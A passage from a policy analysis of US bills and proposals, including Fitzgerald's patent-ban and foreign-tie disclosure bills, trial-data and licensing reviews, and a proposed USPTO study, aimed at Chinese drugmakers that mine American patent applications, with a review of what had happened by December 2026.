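*Fitzgerald, Moolenaar, and Issa Introduce Legislation to Prohibit Adversarial Chinese Patents* (Office of Rep. Scott Fitzgerald, 2026) cites the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE to support the bill. Huawei ranked fourth in US patents granted in 2025 and reported more than $630 million in patent licensing revenue that year, although the government has banned its equipment from US communications infrastructure. ZTE ranked fifth in US patents related to 5G in 2024. Moolenaar complained of "bogus patent lawsuits" against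 Americans. The High Tech Inventors Alliance, which represents large technology companies, supports the bill and named semiconductors, digital infrastructure and AI as the industries at risk.

None of them mentioned drugs. In *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act of 2026 (H.R. 9142)*, Crowell & Moring likewise expects the effects mainly in drones, telecommunications, semiconductors, AI and advanced manufacturing. Kilpatrick's *China Is Not Just Filing More US Patents* finds that Chinese applicants' US filings are concentrated in the USPTO's communications examining group, which is consistent with this. The lists do include some biotechnology companies, and the Defense Department's has included the gene-sequencing company BGI. But a Chinese drug company that reads American applications would be unaffected unless the government listed it or a company tied to it.

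Even if the government listed the Chinese company in the example, that company could still read the US application, patent its own molecule in China and sell it there. The bill would help if the Chinese company had also obtained a US patent on one of the 8,880 unnamed molecules within the American claim. That patent would become unenforceable, so the Chinese company could no longer use it to stop the US company from selling the molecule at home. This is one of the worst cases for an original inventor, but the bill would help only if the Chinese company were listed, whether or not it had copied.

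The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), which favors strong patent rights, opposes the bill. IPWatchdog's *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act Would Limit Patent Rights of National Security-Designated Entities* (2026) reports its objections. C4IP's executive director, Frank Cullen, warned that other countries could retaliate against American innovators, "including by stealing or misappropriating U.S.-owned technology". The group also thinks the bill may conflict with treaties and weaken the principle that patents are secure property. It will count support for the bill against members of Congress in its scorecard.

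Chinese retaliation would be particularly damaging for drug companies. If China made selected American patents unenforceable, a US company that held one would lose the right to stop Chinese competitors from selling its exact molecule in China. China might not respond, or might target other industries, but the sponsors' announcement doesn't address the risk.

The treaty objection is harder to assess. The World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement generally requires members to treat each other's nationals no worse than their own, but it has an exception for essential security interests. The waiver clause uses almost the same phrase, presumably because its drafters had that exception in mind. A ban on a military supplier's patents would be easier to defend than a ban on a cancer drug maker's.

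### Requiring applicants to disclose foreign ties

Fitzgerald introduced a second bill the same day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Adversary Patent Disclosure Act* (2026), or H.R. 9143. It would require every application, including a provisional one, to identify certain people with an ownership interest in the invention. They would be those who, in the previous five years:

- worked for an entity that a foreign adversary owns or controls;
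- took money from a state-backed research fund or a talent scheme with links to a foreign adversary; or
- accepted any other financial reward from such a country for seeking, obtaining or enforcing a patent.

The foreign adversaries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The USPTO could ask for copies of the contracts behind a disclosure and keep them confidential. Small businesses that already make disclosures under certain federal research programs would be exempt.

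The bill would not allow the agency to refuse a patent because of a disclosed tie. It also fits drug companies poorly. Their scientists usually assign inventions to the company, which becomes the only owner and has no former employer to disclose. A Chinese drugmaker would therefore mostly have to report state funding and patent subsidies. Many could have subsidies to report, since local governments in China were paying for patents until recently.

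Those reports could show which applications had state support, which is hard to find out now. Fitzgerald's office asserts that the Chinese Communist Party funds most Chinese-filed US patents at least in part, but cites no study. The reports would not show whether the applicant had used AI or which American applications its chemists had read.

### Restricting trial data, investment and licensing

Measures on market access would make a rival drug less profitable rather than hide the invention. Garthwaite (2026), a health economist at Northwestern University, lists several in a July Fortune article, *Big pharma’s patent cliff meets a new biotech Cold War*. They include the House's Biotech Investment National Security Act, which would require national-security reviews of licensing deals with Chinese companies, and a campaign to stop the FDA from accepting Chinese trial data. He also mentions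 the BIOSECURE Act and a 100% tariff on imported medicines that was due to take effect on 31 July.

A ban on trial data from China would reduce the speed advantage that lets a follower catch up, because a Chinese company might have to repeat its early human trials elsewhere before the FDA would let it proceed. But the ban would not have stopped Antengene, which tested its CD24 antibody in the United States.

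Reviews of licensing deals would more directly address the harm an American start-up fears most, losing a large drugmaker's interest to a cheaper Chinese competitor. Even a short delay for review might persuade a buyer to choose the American drug. But the reviews would cover drugs that Chinese companies discovered themselves as well as those based on American applications. If Banks's concern is copying, reviewers would need some way to tell the two apart, and no public record shows where a drug company got its idea.

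Garthwaite opposes these measures. He argues that a review would work as a ban because timing matters so much in the industry. US companies made 37 deals to license Chinese drugs in the first half of 2025, and he expects European drugmakers such as AstraZeneca and Novartis to take such deals if Americans can't. He does support scrutiny of trials run in Chinese military hospitals or without proper consent. He would hold American companies responsible for how their trials are run, as US law already holds them responsible for bribery abroad.

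Tariffs are even less suited to the problem because they depend on where a company makes a drug. A Chinese-designed molecule made in Ohio would avoid a tariff that might apply to an American-designed molecule made in Ireland.

### Evidence and enforcement

A more modest step would be for Congress to commission a USPTO study of how much Chinese infringement occurs, what kind it is and how it happens. Mark Cohen, the USPTO's first intellectual property attaché in Beijing, suggested this to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 in *Practical Proposals to Address Intellectual Property Misappropriation from China* (Cohen, 2026). The USPTO employs thousands of scientists and engineers, many of them bilingual, and has one of the world's richest technical databases.

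Cohen has seen how a lack of good data can lead to disputed estimates. He advised a commission that estimated American losses from Chinese intellectual property theft at $300 billion or more, then resigned because he thought the figures were overstated and many of the complaints did not concern intellectual property.

A USPTO study could measure how soon Chinese filings follow US applications on the same target. Congress would have to word its request to cover more than infringement. Reading an application and designing a different molecule is not infringement, so a study limited to infringement would miss most patent scraping. The study would cost little compared with the other options, and Lutnick could ask the agency to start one without waiting for Congress.

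Cohen's other proposals mostly concern trade secrets, research policy and Chinese courts. Cohen would let companies enforce noncompete agreements when skilled staff move abroad. An employee of a US company can currently escape such an agreement by moving to California, which doesn't enforce noncompetes, and then joining a foreign competitor. Enforcement could reduce leaks of unpublished drug research, which changes to publication rules would not prevent.

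He also wants the United States to make transparency its top intellectual property demand in trade talks. China published only 31 of 4,213 intellectual property cases from its Supreme People's Court in 2024, according to a trade association he cites, so an American company can't easily learn how that court has treated modified molecules. Few foreigners use Chinese civil courts, though these tend to be fast and relatively cheap, and the limited evidence suggests that foreign patent owners often do well in them. For a company with a Chinese patent, suing there may be more practical than relying on any measure from Washington.

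Gupta, Iancu and colleagues (2025) also concentrate on making patents easier to obtain and enforce. In *Protecting Intellectual Property for National Security*, their report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, they urge the government to let the USPTO keep all its fees and exempt it from hiring freezes. They want examiners to make fewer mistakes, both in granting patents and in refusing them. Like Massie, they favor a presumption that courts will stop infringement. They also want the United States to confront China's abuses through international bodies.

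More examiners with more time could catch derivative applications that should be rejected as obvious. The presumption could help a patent owner block an infringing drug in the United States. The report's key recommendations don't include a limit on publication, even though its authors consider Chinese theft of intellectual property a national-security problem and one of them, Iancu, used to run the USPTO.

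### What has followed the letter

By early December 2026, neither Lutnick nor Squires appeared to have replied publicly to Banks. The USPTO appeared to have issued no rule, proposal or request for comments on patent scraping, and Banks appeared to have introduced no bill on it.

Cavanaugh reports that the agency named Jonathan Spencer its chief AI officer on 22 September, with responsibility for AI and emerging technology. Spencer could take up the issue, but the announcement wasn't about it. Squires sounded more optimistic than Banks when he told a conference on 30 October that AI had the office "questioning everything" and allowed for renewed confidence in the patent system (Davis, 2026, *Squires Says AI Advances Will 'Reinvigorate' The IP System*).

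The USPTO's latest publication project would make applications easier for software to read. FedScoop reports that the agency canceled a planned $5.9 million contract with the company Data Conversion Laboratory before turning to AI suppliers in December.

Lutnick's known complaints about China and patents also concern Chinese patent filings more than Chinese companies reading US applications. At his confirmation hearing, he said that "the Chinese use our patent office against us" and pointed to extremely long applications, Bloomberg Government reported. Tighter rules on length might please him and save examiners time, without affecting a Chinese company that mines other people's applications.

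Congress has had other priorities for the USPTO. At a House hearing in September, several members objected to the agency's growing refusal to review challenged patents and asked whether to put conditions on its power to set fees, according to Law360's *USPTO Policies Spur Reps To Float Conditions On Fee Power*. Some conditions could make it harder to pay for the extra examiners that Gupta and colleagues recommend.

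Massie's bill and both of Fitzgerald's went to the House Judiciary Committee, and none appears to have advanced further. All three will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first, and would then have to be reintroduced. Fitzgerald's bill to ban patents for listed companies was first introduced in 2023 and has already expired once this way.
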